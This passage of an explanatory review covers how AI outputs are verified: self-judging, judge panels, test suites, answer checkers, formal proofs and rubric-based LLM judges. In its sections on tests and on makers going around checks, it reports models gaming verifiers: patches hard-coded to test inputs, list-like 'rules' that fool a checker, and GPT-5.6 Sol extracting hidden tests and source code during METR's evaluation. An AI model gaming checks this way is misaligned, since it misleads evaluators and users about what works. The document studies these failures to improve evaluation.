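Hiding the answer and making the judge work the question out first failed here, although it had helped GPT-4 in the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues. Given an image and question that it had already got wrong, the model gave the same answer, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases. It hadn't seen its earlier answer, so it couldn't have been swayed by it. Asking a model twice is unlikely to help if it can't see something in the image. The models were small, most of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones would presumably see more.

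These errors persist in a loop. When the models used their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds, the loop corrected no more than 5.9% of the initially wrong answers. Between 66.9% and 96.0% of them, depending on the dataset, ended up both wrong and accepted.

Judges can favour their own outputs even when the criteria are precise. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge applies one by one. The criteria were yes-or-no and a program could verify them, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a particular test. The paper measured how often judges wrongly marked failed criteria as satisfied, and divided each judge's rate on its own outputs by its rate on outputs from unrelated models. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the ratio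 was 20.15 for GPT-5 and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though a few judges had ratios of 1 or less.

The GPT-5 ratio needs careful interpretation because GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the ratio probably compares two fairly small rates. It may also include some of the effect Zhou and colleagues found, since GPT-5 is a strong maker and its failures are harder for any judge to spot. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persisted after they controlled for difficulty and judge quality. On the instruction-following tasks, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically significant for only two.

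Self-preference can affect rankings. On HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against rubrics written by people, it shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. The shift was measured against a majority vote of judges from five model families, so it shows disagreement with other models, not distance from the truth.

Self-preference seems to leave the rankings on some benchmarks unchanged. In *CSWBench*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write stories that switch between Chinese and English, and used one GPT model and one DeepSeek model as judges. When they removed the GPT judge's scores for stories by GPT models, the order of the twelve models did not change. A developer who only wants a ranking may therefore be able to tolerate some self-preference.

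But a judge can be biased even if the ranking doesn't change. On the shorter stories, the GPT judge still favoured GPT models by about half a point out of 20, relative to human ratings. When its scores are averaged with the other judge's, that advantage becomes about a quarter of a point, which is close to the leading GPT model's 0.235-point lead over the best model from another company, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also the judge that remained.

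A model can agree with itself and still be wrong. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property and then judge whether it had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer it. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed medical errors. A correlation across ten models cannot show that consistency causes errors, but it counts against using self-agreement as evidence of correctness.

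### Panels of judges

A panel of judges from different companies ought to cover the blind spots of any one judge. The classic argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much of this survives in practice. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The standard of truth was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

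k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/φ, about 2.6 here.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single judge 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

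Judges who differ from the human majority may share a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence pair, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But differences in difficulty accounted for only about 7% of the shortfall in the main analysis and 13.5% in a finer one. A separate test, in which the judges picked the better of two answers, also yielded two effective votes.

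The case for panels is better than these comparisons suggest, because the best judge is only known afterwards. It was Qwen3-32B on one dataset and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. On the main dataset, a judge picked at random would be right about 67.5% of the time on average, 4.5 percentage points less than the panel. A developer with enough correct labels to identify the best judge should probably use that judge alone. Without those labels, a panel is a reasonable way to reduce the risk of relying on a bad judge.

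Agreement within a panel is also informative, but much less than it appears. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the pairs and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% for the whole set. If the judges had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. If a company skipped human review whenever all nine models agreed, about one in eleven of the verdicts it accepted would be wrong.

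### When both misread the specification

Maker and checker can also agree on a wrong answer because both misunderstood the task. Suppose a shop's specification says that customers may return goods for 30 days. The business meant 30 days from delivery, but the model that writes the program counts from the order date. If the same model also writes the tests, they will count from the order date too, and they will all pass.

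A second model that reads the code or the tests will probably pick up the same interpretation. One that reads only the specification might notice the ambiguity, but it may also find the same reading natural. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, connect this to an experiment from long before language models, in which Knight and Leveson found that programs developed independently for the same purpose tended to fail together. Keeping developers apart does not make their mistakes statistically independent, because they work from the same document and can find the same parts of it hard.

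Sion and April looked for this kind of failure in programs written by a language model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote both the programs and the tests from specifications for three small services, such as a room-booking system. A fresh session of the same model then wrote tests from the specification alone, and added more after reading the code. The researchers also planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services. The maker's own tests caught 85.1% of these faults, and the fresh session's tests caught 95.4%.

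The experiment found no shared misreadings, because every program the maker wrote was correct. It did find incomplete testing. In the document service, for instance, the maker correctly tied certain payment keys to the user and not to the login session, but it never tested this, so its tests could not have caught a later change that broke it. The specifications were short and precise, and the maker was strong, so the absence of misreadings here is weak evidence about larger projects with vaguer instructions.

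The fresh sessions did help with ambiguity in another way, by raising questions about the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one specification. Sessions that worked from it before seeing any code raised two of the five in most runs, while the maker raised none. Adding more checkers can't settle what the business meant by "30 days", but a checker that reports the question gives a person the chance to answer it.

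### Fresh context, another model or outside evidence

A fresh context is the easiest remedy, and it works best when the maker could have seen the problem but didn't look, as with the missing tests. The fresh session caught more faults, but not purely because of its context. It also used about 126,000 extra tokens per service looking for faults, and the maker never got the same number of extra tokens for a second round of its own. A fresh context also doesn't help much with an error that the model would make again, as happened with the medical images.

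Independent tests can also be wrong. Only 0.7% of the fresh session's tests required something that the correct program did not do. But under a release rule that blocks a program if any test fails, one bad test is enough to block a correct program. This rule still blocked 8 of 15 correct programs after the researchers fixed a fault in their own test software.

The evidence for using a checker from another model family is mixed. Zhou and colleagues cite a study by Lu and colleagues in which checking across families was particularly effective, and Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. But when Sion and April replaced the fresh Claude session with GPT-5.5, the share of faults caught fell back to 85.1%, the same as for the maker's own tests. They tried only one model from another company, so the result may reflect that model's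 skill at writing tests rather than its family. Pombal and colleagues also found that the quality of the judges contributed more than the diversity of their families. A checker from another family is therefore worth having if it is also a good model, but a weak one can easily be worse than a strong model from the maker's own family.

The most promising remedy is outside evidence, such as the simulator's count in Park and Choi's experiment, because the verdict then depends on more than models' judgments of plausibility.

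Jin and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit from a single model. When the model had accepted an answer that conflicted with one it gave without seeing the first, they reduced the conflict to the smallest visible difference between the two answers. A fresh session then recorded what the image showed on that point, without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This caught 23.9% of the false accepts but also rejected 12.1% of the correct accepts, so a/b rose by only about 16%. A fuller version of the method lowered false accepts by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that hid the original answer, though it still relied on the same model to inspect the image.

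Before adopting any of these remedies, a developer can collect wrong outputs from the maker in use and count how many the proposed checker accepts. If b is around 0.3, a hundred wrong outputs are enough to estimate it to within about 9 percentage points. The developer needs to repeat the count whenever a stronger maker is introduced, because b may well have risen.

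## Programmatic checks: what they establish and what they miss

A programmatic check is ordinary code, so it doesn't share a language model's blind spots, and a confident explanation has no effect on it. But its author has to turn what they want into something a program can measure, and a pass establishes only what the program measured. For example, a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year passes tests for 2020, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900.

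How wide this gap is, and whether it mostly lets wrong outputs through or keeps right ones out, depends on the kind of check.

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer comparison | The final answer matches the reference answer | Whether the reference answer and the reasoning are right |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | What it does on all other inputs |
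| Final-state check | Files, databases and so on ended up as required, where the checker looked | How they got that way and what else changed |
| Constraint check | The output has a stated feature, such as a word count | Whether the output is any good |
| Formal proof | A formal statement follows from accepted axioms | Whether anyone meant that statement |

### Comparing answers

Suppose the reference answer to a probability question is 0.5, and a model ends its solution with "so the probability is 1/2." An answer-comparison program works in three steps:

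1. It extracts the final answer from the text, here "1/2." with its full stop.
2. It normalises the answer by removing whatever doesn't affect the meaning, such as spaces and the full stop. That leaves "1/2".
3. It compares the result with the reference answer. If it compares characters, "1/2" and "0.5" differ and the model gets no credit for a right answer. If it compares values, it divides 1 by 2, gets 0.5 and accepts.

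A program that compares numbers needs a tolerance, because both computers and people round them. An answer of 0.333 is 0.1% away from 1/3. Whether that is close enough depends on the question, but the program usually applies the same tolerance to every question.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) measured how often such programs reject correct answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore a false reject, so nobody had to label the results. She tested four configurations of widely used checkers, two of them settings of the same library, Math-Verify.

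| Configuration | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Cascade (characters, then values, then algebra) | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable. Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewriting it is claimed to handle, so the number of rewrites ranged from 22,953 to 31,266. The cascade also fell short for a different reason than the others. It never rejected a right answer, but it crashed or failed to read the input in about one case in eight. A benchmark that counts crashes as wrong answers without reporting them separately would hide this difference.

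The string normaliser did best overall, but it rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Most failures were more trivial. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX setting, which could accept an expression but reject it with a full stop added. Developers can easily fix this once they know about it.

Real models don't add stray full stops at the rate Xin did, so her figures can't be read as points lost on a benchmark. But false rejects are common in real outputs too. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often rejected because their language, format or notation differed from what the checker was set up to accept. Huang and colleagues, in a comparison Xin cites, found that judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers.

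Answer comparison can also produce false accepts. The cascade allows a difference of one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. This tolerance makes sense for a measured length, but in a problem that asks how many ways there are to seat some guests, 10,001 is wrong. The cascade accepted 16.0% of the answers that were off by one, including every one where the reference was 10,000 or more and none where it was smaller. The other three configurations accepted no such answers at any size.

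Even a check that compares answers perfectly can give wrong results if the reference answers contain mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, are wrong. Lucky guesses also pass, and a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options has a one in four chance of being correct.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

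A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Nobody can try every input, so the usual worry is that there are too few tests. Gupta and Joshi report that models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9% when researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects. The maker gets a bug report and the project's code, and must write a patch that fixes the bug. The patch passes if the tests that failed before now succeed and no other tests break. Each task also has a reference patch, the fix that the project's developers adopted.

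In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) investigated how many of these tasks accept a wrong patch. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 4 the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, and had it propose patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference patch on the same inputs. For 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference patch. One such patch applied its security settings only when it encountered the file names used in the test.

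Gupta and Joshi quote a rate of 28.5% from an earlier version of this audit. That version counted 14 tasks, but on three of them the only "wrong" patches that passed were essentially the same as the reference patch. This mistake is easy to make because a short patch that passes the tests is often correct. When Rajan hid the reference patch from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of the attacker's passing patches were copies of the reference.

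The corrected rate still depends heavily on which model attacks the tests and on what counts as wrong. With the same prompt as Sonnet 4, Sonnet 5.5 found differing patches for 57.8% of the tasks, and for 32.0% when it couldn't see the reference patch. Some of these patches may be legitimate fixes that behave differently only in unimportant cases. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the rates with the reference patch in view fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The 49 tasks also come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects. The 22.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of any general error rate, but it is strong evidence that passing these tests doesn't establish that a patch works.

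Rajan also measured how often wrong patches pass the tests when nobody has asked the maker to cheat. The public training set SWE-smith contains agents' work on coding tasks, selected because the patches passed the tests. Among 873 patches whose text differed from the reference fix, 19.4% gave a different result from that fix on a case described in the bug report. A language model, with no human labelling, judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and the rest of the patches with different results to be harmless or unclear. On the leaderboard of a newer benchmark, DeepSWE, the same kind of review confirmed only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed, though Rajan regards this as a lower bound.

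Having a model write more tests can make matters worse. Of 105 new tests that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so they would have rejected a correct program. Their faults included a wrong import path and an assertion that reversed the function's documented behaviour. The fresh sessions in Sion and April's experiment rarely wrote such faulty tests, but they were testing small services and did not have to block one particular wrong patch inside a large existing project.

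Rajan also had a judge read each new test and decide whether it would block the wrong patch. The judge reported that 7 of 8 vulnerable tasks had been repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one had been. A new test is worth keeping only if the reference patch passes it and the wrong patch fails it, and a developer can check both by running the test on each patch.

### Tests that reject right programs

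A test that the reference patch passes may still reject other correct patches. The developers who fixed the original bug wrote their tests for their own fix, so a test may call a function by a name they chose. If the bug report never mentions that name, a correct patch that uses a different one will fail the test.

In 2026, OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to Rajan's summary. The blog Useful Machines describes the faults more broadly, as material problems in the tests or the problem descriptions, and adds that the 138 were tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. This biases the sample, because models are likely to fail tasks with broken tests. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so the audit establishes faults in about 82 of them, or 16%, and gives no rate for the other 362.

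OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also criticized the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks had appeared in models' training data, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. A broken task may reject correct patches or accept incorrect ones, so the 30% is not a false-reject rate.

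For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and a person reviewed what it flagged. Four combinations of model and software then attempted every task, and a judge decided whether each failure was the model's fault or the task's. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time by Rajan's account. This needn't contradict OpenAI's 30%, since a task can need some repair without being broken.

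Rajan then attacked 100 of the 642 tasks that remained, and 23 still accepted a wrong patch. One of these patches was supposed to rewrite database queries but was just a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. Correcting an overly strict test does not make it cover more inputs.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited a training set, SWE-Gym, and found false rejects on a larger scale. Before an auditing model could declare a test too strict, it had to write an alternative fix and show that the test rejected it. The tests for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%) rejected an alternative that at least one of two auditing models considered valid, and the tests for 963 (43%) rejected one that both considered valid. Running the test proves that it rejects the alternative, but the judgment that the alternative is a reasonable fix is still a model's opinion. The researchers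 usually repaired a task by adding the missing requirement to its description and leaving the tests unchanged. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second audit.

Tests can therefore reject correct solutions as well as accept wrong ones. Test suites for short, self-contained functions mostly have too few cases, while tests borrowed from real projects are often too narrow as well. The same task can have both problems, for example when a test requires one particular function name and calls the function only once.

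### The final state of an environment

When an agent books a flight, edits a file or configures a server, a program can check the result and ignore how the agent reached it. If the task is to cancel a customer's booking, the program checks whether the booking's status in the database is "cancelled".

Checking the final state avoids the narrowness of borrowed tests, because the agent can reach that state by any route. But it misses everything the program doesn't look up. An agent asked to cancel one booking could cancel every booking in the database and still pass, unless the program also checked that the others were unchanged. An agent might disturb any number of things, so the designer has to guess which ones matter.

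Rajan found both kinds of gap in published benchmarks. One task in Terminal-Bench 2, in which agents work from a command line, was to write a program that draws random numbers from any distribution of a certain type. The checker tested the program only on the standard bell curve, and passed one that was wrong for skewed distributions. In a set of scientific tasks, a checker tested each table's row count and minimum value, and gave full marks to a table whose locations had all been replaced with "not a number".

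To find the second fault, Rajan took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks and damaged them in known ways, such as rescaling values or shuffling rows. For 35 tasks, the checker accepted no output that was clearly wrong beyond its stated precision. For the other five, it accepted at least one. An agent told to cheat had already tried four of those five tasks and failed on all four. Attacks find shortcuts that a maker might take, but a checker can also accept wrong outputs that no attacker thinks to try.

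*EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of work in professional engineering software, tested its checkers on two sets of solutions before release. All 96 sampled reference solutions passed, after some review and repair. So did 85 alternative solutions, which used, for example, a different simulation package or a different design. The alternatives matter most because they would expose a test that accepts only its author's own method.

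The wrong submissions were much less demanding tests of the checker. They were either empty or reported results without supplying the files. A checker that rejects an empty folder may still accept a bridge design that omits one load, which is closer to the mistake a capable maker would make.

### Constraints, and rules that were only lists

Some instructions contain a requirement that code can test directly, such as "use no commas" or "write between 40 and 80 words". Constraint checks like these are useful for rejecting outputs, because a text that breaks a clear rule is certainly wrong in that respect. A pass shows that the text meets the requirement, but it is very little evidence of quality. Sixty words of nonsense would pass the word-limit check. Also requiring the word "refund" would not fix this, because nonsense can include that word too.

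A useless output can satisfy a requirement that looks much closer to the real goal than a word count does. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and lists which trains head east and which head west. The model has to find a rule that explains the difference. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and heads east, and train 1 has a blue car and heads west. A good rule is that a train heads east if it has a red car.

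The standard checker applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and confirms that it labels every train correctly. It can't require a particular wording, because many differently written rules are logically equivalent. But "train 0 heads east" also labels both trains correctly, even though it only repeats the data and isn't a rule.

Helff and colleagues exposed such answers by checking each answer again on a renamed copy of the puzzle. Train 0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, while the colours and other features stay the same. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails because the copy contains no train 0. They call this isomorphic perturbation testing, and it needs nothing from the model beyond its original answer.

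GPT-5 nano passed the standard check but failed the renamed one on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and on none of the 250 easiest. GPT-5, the larger model, did so on 4 of the 1,000 puzzles overall. GPT-5 mini did it more often the longer it was allowed to reason, from no puzzles at the lowest setting to more than 80 at the highest. Some answers were plain lists. Others looked like proper rules but had conditions that referred to individual cars by name, which a person skimming them could easily have missed.

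None of the models trained without programs as checkers gave such answers, and the researchers conclude that training with these checkers caused them. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI's models were trained, and two of the three OLMo models with such training never produced a list. Better evidence comes from a controlled run in which Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one against each checker. With the standard checker, the two scores separated after about 250 steps and were 3.5 points apart, out of 10, by step 500. With the renamed copies as the checker, the scores stayed together.

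Renaming catches only rules that rely on names. A rule that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would still pass after any renaming, and it would be just as useless for predicting where the next train is going. Catching that rule would require testing it on trains that were not in the puzzle.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof offers the strongest guarantee of any programmatic check. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts the proof, the statement follows from the axioms in every case it covers, not just a few test cases.

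But someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel has no access to what they meant. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, audited five benchmarks of such problems. One of them, miniF2F, includes a problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad about a triangle with sides a, b and c. It asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

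and then for the cases in which the two sides are equal. (They are equal only if a = b = c.) A widely used Lean version contains the inequality and leaves out the second part. A model can give a flawless proof of this version and have solved half the problem.

Other translations make a problem trivial. An Olympiad shortlist problem in CombiBench concerns an endlessly repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed this as an assumption that no number smaller than N is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and by Lean's definition it is a period of every sequence, because shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumption is therefore always false, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a prover could establish the conclusion without reasoning about the sequence. The benchmark's maintainers have since corrected the translation.

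Translation can also make a true statement false. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction stops at zero, so 9 − 12 is 0. One problem in the FormalMath benchmark is to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5. The number 2 has both forms, with a = 1 and b = 3. But Lean computes 9 − 12 + 5 as 5, and no other b gives 2 either, so the translated statement is false and no model can prove it.

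Errors in a benchmark's problems raise scores when they make a problem easier and lower scores when they make it impossible. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements, two models that had solved none of the originals solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. Repairing a set of weakened statements in another benchmark lowered pass rates. The two kinds of error can partly cancel out, so a benchmark with bad items can still produce a plausible overall score.

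The audit's automatic tools flagged 4,833 suspicious patterns, such as a division without a guard against zero. This total is not a count of errors, because many of the patterns are harmless and the researchers ran the tools on 13 overlapping versions of the five benchmarks. For 398 of the findings, the tools also proved that something was wrong. No such tool can establish that a translation is faithful. When GPT-5.2 compared problems with their translations, it caught 91% of the known mismatches, but only 24% of the mismatches it reported were real.

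When a translation weakens a problem, a proof of the weaker version can also be mistaken for a mathematical discovery. An AI system called Aristotle solved problem 124 from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the version it proved was weaker than the one he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the translation until the system found an easy proof.

When the maker writes both a program and the proof that it works, it may be able to change the statement being proved. A sorting function is easy to verify if it accepts only lists that are already sorted. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes an audit that compares the submitted specification with the original. The maker may add intermediate claims inside the program to help the proof, but it may not add conditions on the input. The audit also rejects any submission that has the verifier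 accept a claim without proof. A rejection stands even if the verifier accepts the submission, and a rejected submission scores lower than no submission.

The software around the kernel also needs care. Until version 4.20.0, a bug let Lean report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked, and at least three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed proofs relied on it, according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues.

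### When the maker goes around the check

Even a good test measures the wrong thing if the maker can find out what it contains. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate is based on more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

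In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software. By cheating it meant exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and on another it retrieved hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

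| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, though all three are based on the same attempts by the same model. None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether it could. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that estimate's interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Even the lowest estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because an undetected cheat still counts as a success.

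METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

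## Language-model judges and rubrics: what they measure and how they are validated

A program can confirm that an agent issued a refund, but not that the agent explained it clearly to the customer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends using programs wherever they work and language-model judges where they don't, such as on tasks with too many good answers to list in advance.

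The best argument for using a language-model judge on such tasks is that human review is so slow. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 items, or about 12 minutes per item. A training run can easily need millions of verdicts.

### Four forms of judging

| Form | What the judge does | When to use it | Main difficulty |
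|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Rates one output on a scale, such as 1 to 10 | Quick monitoring of one system | A 7 has no fixed meaning |
| Choice between two | Picks the better of two outputs | Ranking models or versions | The better output may still be bad |
| Comparison with a reference | Decides whether an output matches a stored answer | Questions with a known answer that people can word in many ways | The reference answer may be wrong or incomplete |
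| Rubric | Marks a list of criteria one by one | Long outputs with several separate requirements | Somebody has to choose the right criteria |

Choosing between two outputs is often easier than scoring one, because the judge doesn't need a fixed standard for what a 7 means. But the order of the outputs can affect the choice, and Pombal and colleagues report that judges' preference for their own outputs is strongest in pairwise comparison. A rubric avoids both the numerical scale and the ordering, but it can become very large. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, has 48,562 distinct criteria for 5,000 conversations.

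### Written reasoning or a bare verdict

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Others are classifiers, which return only a label or a number. A recent example is TypeSafe AI's Jev, which the software developer Simon Willison describes as a model that reads text but returns only numbers, for categories, yes-or-no questions and ratings, each with a confidence score.

A classifier is usually cheaper to run, and a developer can make it stricter by raising the threshold. If a judge writes out its reasoning, the developer can read it when a verdict looks wrong, though the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

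In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured what the reasoning adds. They built 3,486 items, each consisting of an instruction, a model's response and one criterion, and had judges decide whether the response met the criterion. They also compared marking one criterion at a time with marking the whole list at once. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. It equals (1 + J)/2, so a coin toss scores 50%.

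| | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole list, bare verdicts | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole list, with reasoning | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One criterion at a time, bare verdict | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One criterion at a time, with reasoning | 77.4% | 82.2% |

Pan and colleagues' results probably overstate the advantage of marking criteria one at a time. They kept only items on which four judges had disagreed when marking whole lists, so for every item, at least one judge had already made a mistake when marking that way. GPT-4.1 was one of those judges, and its earlier verdicts helped to set many of the labels. Qwen2.5-32B was not one of the four, so its gain of 7.5 points is better evidence. Peng and colleagues, who did not choose their items this way, also found that marking several criteria at once reduced accuracy.

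Marking criteria one at a time takes more computation, since a judge with ten criteria has to read the output ten times. It also doesn't make judges interchangeable. When three judges marked the same responses to another benchmark on all criteria at once, without giving reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave a score of 55% and GPT-4o gave 80%. When they gave reasoning and marked one criterion at a time, the scores still ranged from 62% to 74%. A model's score therefore means little without the name of the judge. In training, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that changing the judge changes the trained model even when the rubric stays the same.

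### From a vague question to a rubric

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a support agent handled a frustrated customer's refund request well. Two people could easily disagree, because one cares about the tone and the other about the money.

Anthropic uses this task as an example and replaces the question with three criteria for a judge: whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its response on the policy it had looked up. Programs check the rest, including whether the refund went through and the agent verified the customer's identity.

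These criteria are better than the original question, but they are still hard to mark. Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and "showed empathy" would often fail it. "Explained clearly" combines several requirements, so a judge has to decide what to do when the agent meets only some of them. A version that is easier to mark might be:

| Criterion | Weight |
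|---|---|
| The agent mentions the specific problem that the customer described | 1 |
| The agent states the amount of the refund | 2 |
| The agent gives a date or a number of days for the money to arrive | 2 |
| Everything the agent says about refunds agrees with the policy it retrieved | 3 |
| The agent blames the customer for the problem | −2 |

The negative weight marks something the agent should avoid. A common scoring rule adds the weights of the positive criteria the output meets and the absolute values of the weights for the negative criteria it avoids, then divides by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. An agent that does everything right except say when the money will arrive scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 2)/10, or 0.8.

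The judge can't mark the fourth criterion unless it receives the policy. Anthropic advises letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, so it doesn't make something up. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria they collected because nobody could mark them reliably. One required the "most up-to-date" information but gave no date or source to compare against.

The new criteria also don't fully capture empathy. The first is easier to mark, but an agent can meet it by mentioning the customer's problem coldly. Any rewrite of this kind risks making judges more consistent on a question that matters less.

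### Position, length and style

Factors unrelated to quality can influence judges. Position bias means preferring an output because it came first or second. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two answers in 2023, GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. They also padded answers with reworded versions of points already made. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

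Those models are long obsolete, but the usual remedy for position bias is still used. Pombal and colleagues run every comparison twice, once with the outputs in each order. If the two runs pick different winners, the result is a tie. If one run picks a winner and the other is a tie, the winner stands. This stops order from deciding the result, but it doubles the number of judge calls and doesn't make the judge any better at telling the outputs apart.

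Swapping the order of two outputs doesn't correct for a judge's bias towards length or style, because these are the same in either order. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of judges used in safety tests, cites two studies of style. Feuer and colleagues found in 2024 that judges gave more weight to politeness, formatting and apparent completeness than to factual correctness and safety. In 2025, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that adding an apology to the start of a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. That figure is a worst case, but the bias is a problem in safety tests because a model could look safer just by apologising more.

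### Comparing a judge with people

To validate a judge, a developer has people and the judge mark the same sample of outputs, then compares their verdicts. The percentage of verdicts that match can be badly misleading. If people rate 90 of 100 outputs as good, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the bad outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

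κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

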